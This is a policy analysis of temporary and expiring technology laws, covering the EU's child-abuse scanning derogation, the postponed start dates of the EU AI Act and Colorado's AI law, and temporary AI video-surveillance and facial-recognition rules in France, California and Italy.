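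The new permission, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July 2026. It ends on the date the Commission originally asked for and covers almost everything the Council wanted.

| | 2021 permission | Parliament's offer, March 2026 | 2026 permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown images | Yes | Only if flagged | Yes |
| Grooming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encrypted messages | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
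| Whose messages | All users | Suspects only | All users |
| End date | 3 April 2026, as extended | 3 August 2027 | 3 April 2028 |

In exchange, the governments accepted almost four months in which scanning had no clear legal basis. How serious that gap was depends on what companies did in those months.

### What happened to detection during the gap

Many officials expected reports of abuse to collapse. Catherine De Bolle, the director of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concerns about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office warned of a drastic fall in reports. They had in mind an earlier gap in the permission, when reports had dropped sharply.

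That gap began in December 2020, when the stricter confidentiality rules first applied to messaging apps, and lasted until the EU adopted the original permission in the summer of 2021. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes them to police around the world. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) says reports for EU countries fell by about 58%. Freshfields and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, give the same figure and say the fall took 18 weeks.

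Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning after the permission expired in 2026, as they had announced. Their joint statement, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (Microsoft, 2026), called the expiry an "irresponsible failure". *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that they relied instead on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and on their own terms of service. According to IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’*, scanning was now illegal, but the Digital Services Act still made the companies responsible for removing illegal content.

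German police kept receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, and the drastic fall they had predicted had not happened by late June. Meister obtained figures from the police and from the government's answer to a member of the German parliament, and they showed a slight fall after April. The police said that monthly numbers often fluctuate considerably and that they could not yet link the fall to the lapse.

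The German figures are not enough to support Meister's conclusion that the EU doesn't need a law permitting voluntary scanning. Reports kept coming because a few very large companies were willing to scan without the permission, and a regulator or a court could have told them to stop. The figures also cover only one country and less than three months of the gap, and they include reports that never depended on the permission, which covered messaging and webmail but not, for example, public posts.

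The permission was missing in both 2020 and 2026, but reports fell by more than half in 2020 and, at least in Germany, hardly at all in 2026. The simplest explanation is that important providers stopped or reduced their scanning in 2020 and the main ones did not in 2026. If that is right, the number of reports depends more on what a handful of companies decide than on the law. Smaller firms without large legal departments may well have been more cautious in 2026, but the German totals would not show it.

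### What reports can and cannot measure

Companies file a report when they find suspected abuse. If they search less, the number of reports falls even when the amount of abuse stays the same, so the 58% drop measures a fall in detection rather than in abuse. The drop may still have done harm, since any one of the missing reports might have led police to a child.

The totals also include many reports that turn out not to concern a crime. German police classify only slightly more than half of the reports they receive through NCMEC as relevant under criminal law. Several reports can concern the same image, and a single report can expose years of abuse. The regulation's preamble notes that such statistics also do not capture the harm to victims whose pictures keep circulating long after the abuse.

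The numbers of children identified and offenders convicted would be a better measure of whether scanning works. Under the new regulation, each member state must publish both every year, starting by the end of July 2027, and must separate new cases from repeated reports where it can. Companies must publish their false positives. The Commission must then report on the whole system, including whether the scanning is proportionate, within 18 months of the regulation entering into force.

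That report is due around the end of January 2028, about nine weeks before the permission expires. The Commission proposed the last extension fifteen weeks before expiry, and even that was too late for legislators to reach an agreement. Unless the Commission reports early, legislators will probably have to take their positions on the next extension before they have read the evidence for it.

### The arguments for and against scanning

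Child-protection groups point out that when abusers share images privately, the police rarely learn of the victims except through scanning. IWF's *EU failure on temporary derogation puts children at risk* (2026) argues that reports to the police fall when detection stops, citing what happened in 2020. More than 240 organisations condemned the lapse, according to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*. Thorn, an American organisation that fights child sexual exploitation, says that the tools already exist and that companies lack only a clear legal basis for using them.

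The main argument for a broad permission is that hashing finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it does little for a child whose abuse began last month. Detecting new images and grooming could help while the abuse is still going on, or before it starts. Limiting scanning to suspects has a similar weakness, because it cannot find people whom nobody yet suspects.

The privacy groups object that scanning treats every user as a suspect. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on privacy must be necessary and proportionate, and EDRi argues that searching everyone's messages fails that test when the authorities could search only those of suspects. It makes little difference to users that the scanning is voluntary, because the company makes that choice for them. The high share of irrelevant reports makes the problem worse. A member of the German parliament quoted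 by Meister says that many of the mistaken reports intrude on the intimate lives of minors, whom the scanning is supposed to protect.

Supporters of scanning also have a practical reason to consider narrower rules, because if a court strikes down a broad permission, companies lose all of it at once. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports the Green negotiator Markéta Gregorová's view that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. Her prediction may be wrong, but a permission that covers only suspects and known images would clearly be at less risk of being struck down.

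The evidence from the two gaps can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't show how many reports help a child or whether a targeted system would have produced the same ones. It bears only on whether reports fall when companies stop scanning, which hardly anyone denies. The two sides are not that far apart on known images, since Parliament's own version allowed hashing. They disagree most about whose messages a company may search.

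### The permanent law in December 2026

Negotiators had planned to finish the permanent law by 29 June 2026. They settled most of it in the first half of the year, and by June had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) sums up the remaining dispute as whether companies may scan all users voluntarily or must scan suspects under an order. A sixth round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on this, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

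The governments also disagree about what voluntary scanning should cover. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine countries favour including known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. France and Hungary treat the inclusion of grooming as a red line.

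Ireland, which took over the Council presidency in July, has tried to get around the deadlock. Rudl reports that Ireland had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but that the other political groups' negotiators would not support them. According to the cable, the presidency was considering approaching the leaders of those groups instead. The presidency has denied contacting them.

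The latest proposals have moved further from Parliament's position. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Ireland proposes in a document leaked on 1 December to drop the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Another proposal under discussion would continue voluntary scanning and also let authorities issue fairly broad detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous as a compromise, because Parliament wanted targeted measures instead of mass scanning.

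Negotiators face outside pressure from both sides. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The IWF has urged Ireland to finish the law "without delay", O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. The ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and negotiators plan to conclude on 8 December, but they had not yet agreed on the central points.

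If those talks fail, the temporary permission still lets companies scan unencrypted messages for all three kinds of material until April 2028. The Council is therefore under much less pressure than it was last spring, and Parliament has to make concessions if it wants targeted searches before then. EDRi is encouraged by the July votes, because Parliament can reject a deal on the permanent law by a simple majority in its first reading. But the Council could respond as it did in July, by sending its own text back for a second reading.

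The Council's advantage will shrink as the expiry date approaches. After 3 April 2028 the confidentiality rule applies in full again, and the IWF already warns that the same uncertainty could return. Another lapse would be the third gap in less than eight years.

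## Start dates of the EU AI Act and the Colorado AI Act

Strict AI laws in the EU and Colorado were due to take effect in the summer of 2026 unless legislators acted, and neither law kept its start date. As with the scanning permission, doing nothing would have left companies under tighter rules, but these rules were new and no company had yet had to comply with them. The laws' defenders only had to wait, while anyone who wanted the rules softened had to win a vote before the start date.

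### Duties without standards

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, such as software for hiring, policing or border control. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices and toys. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, check their training data, document the system and make human oversight possible. These duties were set to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I.

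EU law presumes that a company complies with these duties if it follows the harmonised standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards for high-risk AI were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that check products before sale, according to the Commission's proposal as circulated by the Council of the EU. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" in place of missing standards, but those were not ready either. Article 56(9) similarly lets the Commission write common rules if a code of practice for general-purpose models is late.

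The duties would still have applied in August. Each company would have had to decide for itself what counted as adequate accuracy or oversight, and a regulator might later have disagreed.

### A start date tied to the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties in Annex III would have begun six months after a Commission decision confirming that standards or other compliance tools were available, and those in Annex I twelve months after it. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would have begun anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

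If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 March 2027, the Annex III duties would have started on 1 September, three months before the final date. A declaration after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when those duties started, because the final date would have come first.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, points out that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. The Commission had such a choice, since Parliament and the Council soon chose a different design.

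Business groups disagreed about the design too. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the start tied to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year between the standards and the start of the duties. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred fixed dates and proposed the two dates that the Commission had meant as final limits. One objection to the conditional start was that companies could not plan around it. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called it a "moving target", because the Commission could have started the countdown whenever it judged the tools to be ready.

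*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) records that the Council chose fixed dates on 13 March 2026 and that two parliamentary committees did the same on 18 March. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, on the same day it refused to extend the scanning permission. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for the fixed dates.

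The fixed dates were the latest that the Commission's plan would have allowed. Companies therefore know when the rules will start and lose no time to prepare. But the people the law is meant to protect, such as job applicants, will have to wait until December 2027 for its protections, even if the standards are finished well before then.

There is still a good argument for fixed dates. If a law starts only once standards are ready, companies that dislike the law have a reason to want the standards late, and some companies can influence how quickly they are written. With a fixed date, late standards are mainly a problem for the companies themselves. The Commission's final dates would have limited what anyone could gain by stalling, but some incentive to stall would have remained.

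Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that the Commission has no power to change the new dates. Any further delay will need another act of Parliament and the Council, and if they can't agree on one, the duties will begin on those dates.

### The failed talks and the deal

By late April 2026 the EU institutions had agreed on the dates, but the duties for Annex III were still due in three months. On 28 April negotiators met to settle the rest of the Omnibus and stopped after twelve hours without an agreement.

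They had disagreed mainly about AI in regulated products. The product laws in Section A of Annex I apply alongside the AI Act's high-risk duties, while the AI requirements for products in Section B come almost entirely through the law for that sector. Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as one of the Omnibus's most significant structural changes. According to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, German industry and Chancellor Friedrich Merz strongly supported the move. A Siemens spokesperson said the reform had to end "double regulation".

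The Council refused, and some of Parliament's negotiators also had doubts. Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, warned that the change would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the two members responsible for the file, as saying it could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council also disagreed on the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

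The product duties that caused the breakdown were not due until August 2027. The urgent deadline was for the Annex III duties, and none of the negotiators disputed its new date. The institutions could in principle have postponed the Annex III duties in a short separate act and argued about products afterwards. Because both issues stayed in one bill, anyone who wanted relief for industrial products could hold up the postponement until they got it. This is the kind of bundling described in the bargaining model.

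However, Parliament's majority wanted the postponement as much as the Council did, and would also have lost it if the talks had failed for good. In the meantime, companies did not know which date to prepare for. Casovan wrote that the August deadline was still law, but that it was hard to imagine the institutions letting it take effect. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak complained that European companies that "did their homework now face regulatory chaos".

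The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, nine days after the breakdown. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. EU laws enter into force on the twentieth day after publication unless they name another date. That would have been 13 August, after the high-risk duties had begun, so the legislators cut the wait to three days.

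### What each side obtained

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties start | 6 months after a readiness decision, by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I duties start | 12 months after a readiness decision, by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Regulated products | No change to the list | Sector law for all of them | Sector law for machinery only |
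| Nudifier apps | No ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Extra time for existing generators to mark AI content | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Not required | Simplified | Simplified |
| Training staff in AI | No duty on companies | Companies must support it | Companies must support it |

Parliament got what it wanted for only one of the twelve product laws, the one on machinery, but the Commission must still write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because sector law already protects people equally well. The Council kept most of the Act's structure, and industry can argue for exemptions again, this time to the Commission.

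The nudifier ban had support on both sides. Spain had proposed one in the Council, where Belgium agreed with the aim but warned that it shouldn't delay the Omnibus, according to comments published by the Council of the EU. The final version forbids companies to sell a system intended to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

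The ban could become law quickly because it was in a bill that had to pass before August. It may also have made the postponement easier to defend, since members could say they had voted for a new protection as well as a delay. McNamara called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

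### Systems already on the market

The postponement can have effects long after it ends. Under Article 111 of the amended Act, the high-risk duties don't apply to a system that reached the market before the start date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a system's type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy before the start date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements.

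Under the original date, a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2026 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it is exempt, and in 2030 a private employer could still buy the same version without the provider having met the high-risk requirements. The postponement therefore added sixteen months' worth of stand-alone systems to the exempt group. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

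How much the exemption matters depends on how often companies redesign their systems and what regulators regard as a significant change. AI software changes quickly, so many exemptions may be short. But the rule gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid large changes, even ones that would make the product safer. The later start date lets more products qualify for an exemption that was already in the original Act and serves a legitimate purpose, since it would be harsh to make a lawful product unlawful overnight.

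### Powers that renew themselves

Another time limit in the AI Act has the opposite default. The Commission can change some of the Act's details through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers lent by Parliament and the Council. For example, it can add high-risk uses to Annex III or change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The industry group CCIA complained that the Omnibus had failed to raise this "outdated" computing threshold, according to Euronews (2025).

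Article 97 grants most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on their use at least nine months before the five years end. The powers then renew for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a period ends. The Omnibus applies the same terms to the new power to limit overlapping duties, with the first five years running from 27 July 2026.

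The first period ends in the summer of 2029, so the deadline to object will fall around the beginning of May that year. Under Article 97, the Commission keeps its powers if both institutions are inactive or divided, but either one can end them by objecting. The scanning permission, by contrast, needed the agreement of both to continue.

This arrangement suits powers that companies and officials rely on for routine updates, because a crowded parliamentary calendar can't end them by accident. But it does little to test whether the powers are still a good idea. Parliament or the Council can also revoke a power at any time, so the renewal date adds little except a report and a reason to look at it. Under the EU treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to revoke a power, the same threshold that opponents of scanning failed to reach in July.

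### Colorado's postponement

Colorado passed its first AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, housing, health care and lending decisions, and required companies to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Governor Jared Polis signed it despite expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group that favours strong state laws on AI.

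The Colorado AI Act was to take effect on 1 February 2026, which left legislators nearly two years to amend it. They tried and failed in the 2025 regular session. Governor Polis then called a special session that summer, partly to address the law, but legislators again could not agree on its content and only postponed the start date to 30 June 2026.

The postponement left every duty in place and gave legislators one more regular session to negotiate. If they failed, as they had twice before, the strict law would still take effect by default.

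### The court order and the replacement

The default became much less certain in April 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing in part that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The US administration wants federal law to override state AI laws, and its Department of Justice asked to join the case. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law on 27 April. Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

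Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court order. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill by 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, Polis signed the bill two days later, and the 2024 law never took effect.

In the bargaining model, a court order can matter a lot. Suppose the old law is at 80 on the strictness scale, its supporters' ideal is 70, and its critics' ideal is 30. If the old law is certain to start, the supporters will accept only a replacement between 60 and 80, so critics who control the text would get 60. Now suppose there is an even chance that a court will strike the law down and leave no rule, which is 0 on the scale. The supporters would end up 10 points from their ideal if the law survives and 70 if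 it doesn't, or 40 on average. They will therefore accept anything from 30 upwards, and the critics can get their ideal of 30.

The numbers are invented. The court order also can't explain the whole result, because legislators had been working on a revision since 2024, and a bill that appears four days after an order has usually been in preparation for longer. Still, supporters of the old law had less reason to hold out in May than in 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original law, was one of the replacement's main sponsors.

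The lopsided votes should be interpreted with some caution for the same reason. They show that nearly every legislator preferred the new law to keeping the existing one. By then, the existing law was held up by litigation, and even some of its supporters wanted to change it.

### What Colorado dropped and kept

The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence a decision about someone's job, education, housing, loan, insurance, health care or access to public services.

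| Dropped from the 2024 law | In force from 2027 |
|---|---|
| Duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Notice to people that a company is using such a tool |
| Risk management programmes | An explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Impact assessments | A right to see and correct the personal data used |
| Reports to the attorney general | A right to ask for human review of an unfavourable decision |
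| | Technical documentation from developers to the companies using their tools |

Most of the provisions that disappeared were meant to prevent harm before a tool made any decisions, and those that remain mostly help people after an unfavourable decision. This reduces protection, because someone whom a hiring tool rejects can ask for a review but can't easily see that the tool rejects a whole group too often, which an impact assessment might have found. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and the new act sets out how courts should divide the blame between a tool's developer and the company using it. The act also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

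Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible. When that requirement expires, enforcement will become stricter without a vote. Many companies won't be affected, because the act exempts several industries to the extent that they comply with other laws.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date again, although EPIC thinks the changes may leave little of the case to argue about. Colorado also has a smaller version of the EU's readiness problem. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the rules explaining what companies must disclose after an unfavourable decision, and the duty to disclose begins the same day.

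### Who gains from a delay

Industry's case for postponement is strongest where companies depended on somebody else's work. A provider can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, or ask an inspection body to approve a product if the government hasn't yet authorised one. Companies that guessed at the requirements might have had to redo their work. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. DigitalEurope, a trade association, cited up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs, but it was arguing for wider changes, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

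Not all businesses wanted the law changed. Niestadt reports that smaller companies mainly asked for guidance and simpler ways to comply. The delay gives them more time, but it doesn't provide the help they asked for.

Consumer and civil rights groups disputed that a delay was needed. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". A delay also rewards companies that did not prepare. A firm that hired compliance staff and tested its systems for August 2026 has paid for work that its competitors could put off. Next time, more firms will expect a postponement and wait. Fewer will then be ready, which makes the next request for a delay more persuasive.

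The argument also applies to governments. Some national authorities were late because member states had not set them up, and those governments then voted in the Council for a postponement that their lateness had helped to justify. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned after the failed talks that the dispute was also undermining the work on standards.

I find it hard to say that either deadline produced a better law, with the nudifier ban as the clearest exception.

 

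As the EU deadline approached, legislators mostly delayed the duties, though they also lightened those for machinery and softened the rule on staff training. Colorado's legislators only delayed their law before the first deadline but weakened it before the second, so an approaching start date does not by itself determine what legislators will do. Both sets of duties changed before anyone had complied with them, so nobody had evidence of how they worked in practice.

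The EU will face the same default again on 2 December 2027. Its regulation calls for the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but sets no consequence if they are late. Companies would then have to comply without them unless Parliament and the Council agreed on another postponement.

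## Temporary rules on AI surveillance in France, California and Italy

France temporarily allowed its police to use AI to analyse live camera images, while California and Italy temporarily banned some uses of facial recognition. When the rules expired, the French police needed a new vote to continue, whereas supporters of the bans in California and Italy needed one to keep them.

### What France allowed for the Olympics

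In spring 2023, more than a year before the Paris Olympics, the French parliament allowed algorithms to analyse images from surveillance cameras and drones. Article 10 of the Olympics law authorised this as an experiment until 31 March 2025. Police and transport operators could use the software at sports, leisure and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on the public transport serving those events.

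The software searched for eight kinds of event that the government had listed by decree: a person or vehicle going the wrong way, someone in a closed-off area, a dense crowd, a sudden crowd movement, an abandoned object, a weapon, a person on the ground, or a fire.

A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, copied the law's main safeguards for use in another bill. The software could not use biometric data or facial recognition, and operators could not link it to other databases. It could only draw attention to an event, and an alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. Staff had to remain in control of the software. The local prefect, who represents the state, had to authorise each use for up to a month at a time.

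The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, accepted the experiment in May 2023. Privacy International's *AI Surveillance at 2024 Paris Olympics challenge* describes how the campaign group and seven others had opposed it, arguing that the law did not define clearly enough which technology the authorities could use and when. Privacy International says renewing the authorisation every month does nothing to show that the surveillance is necessary or proportionate.

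The ban on facial recognition is still an important limit, because software can detect an abandoned bag without identifying who left it. But the software analyses everyone who walks past the camera. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, has warned that such tools change the nature of video surveillance and could lead to general monitoring of public space.

### What the evaluation found

The law required an independent evaluation, and a committee chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux reported in early 2025. It found that the software's performance varied widely with the event, the operator and the camera position. The software did fairly well at spotting people in closed-off areas. It was less dependable at judging crowd density, raised many false alarms over abandoned objects, and did poorly at detecting fires and people on the ground.

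Software that is right about almost every scene can still be of little use in a control room, because false alarms are hard to avoid when real incidents are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software checks 100,000 scenes, ten of which show a real incident. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other scenes, it will produce about 100 false alarms. Staff would then spend most of their time on scenes where nothing had happened.

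French politicians drew opposite conclusions from the results. Writing for the Socialist group in *Amendement N°CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued that the evaluations had shown the software to be plainly ineffective. They also cited a legal scholar's warning that staff would tend to trust the software too much. Because the system records its alerts, officers may later have to explain why they ignored one, but can blame the software if they follow one that is mistaken.

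A member of the Assemblée nationale's law committee considered the evaluations inconclusive. In the member's view, the authorities had too little time before the Games to choose the software and configure it properly, and France would repeat the mistake in 2030 unless it prepared earlier.

Time pressure could well explain some of the errors, but anyone who wants an extension can conveniently use the same argument to turn a poor result into a reason for more testing. Given the uneven results, it would have been more natural to continue the uses that worked and drop the rest. Parliament did not do this, and the later extensions left the choice of events to the government.

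### The lapse and the return of the experiment

Supporters tried to prolong the experiment before anyone had evaluated it. In May 2024, two months before the Olympics opened, the law committee examined a bill to extend it until 2027. Renaissance Numérique criticised the haste in *Proposed law on algorithmic video surveillance* (2024), noting that the evaluation was not expected until March 2025. It had already objected that nearly two years was too long for the original experiment.

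That bill did not become law. In early 2025, supporters added an extension to a transport security bill instead, and parliament passed it. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. It ruled that the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, according to a submission to the Council on another law by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group. The judges did not have to decide whether extending the surveillance was justified.

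The permission had already expired on 31 March, so this was a lapse, caused by a procedural rule that limits bundling. A French government can't save an expiring measure by attaching it to just any bill before parliament, which makes the default harder to avoid than in a system without such a rule.

The next bill was more obviously linked to the experiment. France is to host the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the law on organising those Games, dated 20 March 2026, revived the experiment until 31 December 2027. The earlier permission had lapsed almost a year before.

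The new end date fell more than two years before the Games. *Amendement N° 69* (Regol, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025), proposed on behalf of the Greens, would have allowed the software only from September 2029 to March 2030, but the Assemblée rejected it. An early start made sense if the aim was to test the software properly, but with that end date the police would need another extension to use it at the Games.

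The government soon asked for an extension. On 26 May 2026, about two months after the experiment had returned, the upper house, the Sénat, voted to extend it to 31 December 2030. The extension was Article 19 of RIPOST, a large public-order bill that also dealt with illegal raves and street racing.

### What happened after the Sénat's vote

The extension nearly failed in the Assemblée. In June, its law committee deleted the article by adopting the Socialist amendment. In *Amendement N°847*, Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2026) called the software "operationally useful" and proposed restoring the article in the Sénat's wording, but nobody defended their amendment in the debate. The full Assemblée still restored the article in a slightly different form, and the bill returned to the Sénat on 17 July with the 2030 date unchanged.

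A joint committee of both houses then settled the differences in *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (Sénat, 2026), registered on 20 July, and parliament adopted the law the next day. The Constitutional Council approved most of it on 14 August but struck out several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension survived and is Article 50 of the published law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

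The law also allows the software in many more places. Previously, the authorities could use it only around particular events. They can now use it in and around buildings and public places that are permanently at particular risk, or at risk because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places qualify. La Quadrature du Net points out that this could affect every town in France, and that officials have already interpreted the risk broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts.

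The Assemblée did obtain some limits. The wording that Ciotti and colleagues attributed to the Sénat expressly included public roads, but the final text does not. That wording would also have let the software run in all the newly covered places for as long as the cameras were authorised. The text that the Sénat approved on 21 July allows this only in places at permanent risk. Authorisations based on exceptional circumstances last up to three months and can be renewed. La Quadrature du Net describes the limit in the published law simply as three months, renewable without end while the threat persists.

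The law of March 2026 required the government to give parliament a new evaluation by 30 September 2027, three months before the experiment was due to end. RIPOST postponed both dates by three years. Legislators thus extended the experiment without waiting for the second evaluation they had ordered. The next one is still due only three months before the experiment expires, which leaves little time for a proper debate, although it should at least cover the 2030 Games.

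Opponents doubt that the experiment will end in 2030. La Quadrature du Net calls the extensions a "strategy of small steps" that avoids a real public debate about whether France wants this kind of surveillance. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's adviser on draft laws, warned in its opinion on the RIPOST bill that legislators tend to extend exceptional measures in stages or later make them permanent. A bill to allow the technology generally is already waiting in a Sénat committee (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it in May 2026, two weeks before the Sénat voted for the longer experiment.

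### French law without the permission

A dispute in Nice shows what French law allows without special permission. The city had connected software to the cameras outside its schools. During school hours, the software continuously looked for illegally parked vehicles and alerted the municipal police. The CNIL concluded in May 2025 that the law did not allow this, and Nice asked the Conseil d'État to annul that opinion.

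On 30 January 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled against the city of Nice. French law lets public authorities install cameras in public places but does not mention algorithms that analyse the images systematically and automatically. The court held that this silence "cannot be interpreted as authorising them", and it found no other legislation that authorised them.

The ruling's reasoning also applies to the Olympic experiment, although the Nice system was not part of it. Once the permission lapses, the police have to turn the software off, even though no law specifically forbids it. That was the case when the ruling came, during the gap in the permission, and it will be again if parliament does nothing before the end of 2030.

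This default covers only the continuous analysis of live images in public places. Separate legislation already allows investigators to run software over stored recordings in a criminal investigation, according to a report to the Assemblée nationale on a bill for shopkeepers. The police would therefore keep some of their tools even without the permission.

Not everyone obeys the default, either. Some French shops use software that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft. According to La Quadrature du Net, shops are still widely installing it, although both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal. The group strongly opposes the software, but its account suggests that many shopkeepers are undeterred by the threat of enforcement.

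### California's ban

California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras began on 1 January 2020 and lapsed three years later. Much of the argument for the ban was that the technology made mistakes. In August 2019, while the bill was before the legislature, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare photographs of the state's 120 legislators with a database of police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 26 of them, including Phil Ting, the bill's author.

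The objection about errors suited a temporary ban, because errors may become rarer. An end date also made the ban easier to accept for members who did not want to rule out a police tool forever.

But campaigners' second objection was that facial recognition would let officers identify members of the public with body cameras, which police forces had adopted so that the public could hold officers to account. More accurate software would make identification easier. Anyone convinced by this objection had no reason to want the ban to end in 2023 or any other year.

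Senator Steven Bradford tried to make the ban permanent before it expired, but his 2022 bill, SB 1038, failed in the state Senate. The 2023 bill to bring the ban back did not become law either, even after the proposed ban was shortened to three years. Police organisations opposed both bills.

After the lapse, California's default was the opposite of France's, and police departments could use facial recognition unless something else prevented it. A city could still forbid it, as San Francisco had done for its own departments in 2019. Police also remained bound by the Constitution and ordinary civil rights law, neither of which prohibits facial recognition in general.

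The ban was narrow. While it was in force, detectives could still run a photograph from a shop's security camera through a facial recognition system, which is probably a more common police use than live identification through a body camera. Its expiry therefore removed one limit on a technology that the state's police could already use in other ways.

### Italy's moratorium

Italy's ban covered more places and more users. In December 2021, parliament suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places and places open to the public. The ban applied to private companies as well as public authorities. It was to last until Italy adopted a law on the subject or until 31 December 2023, whichever came first.

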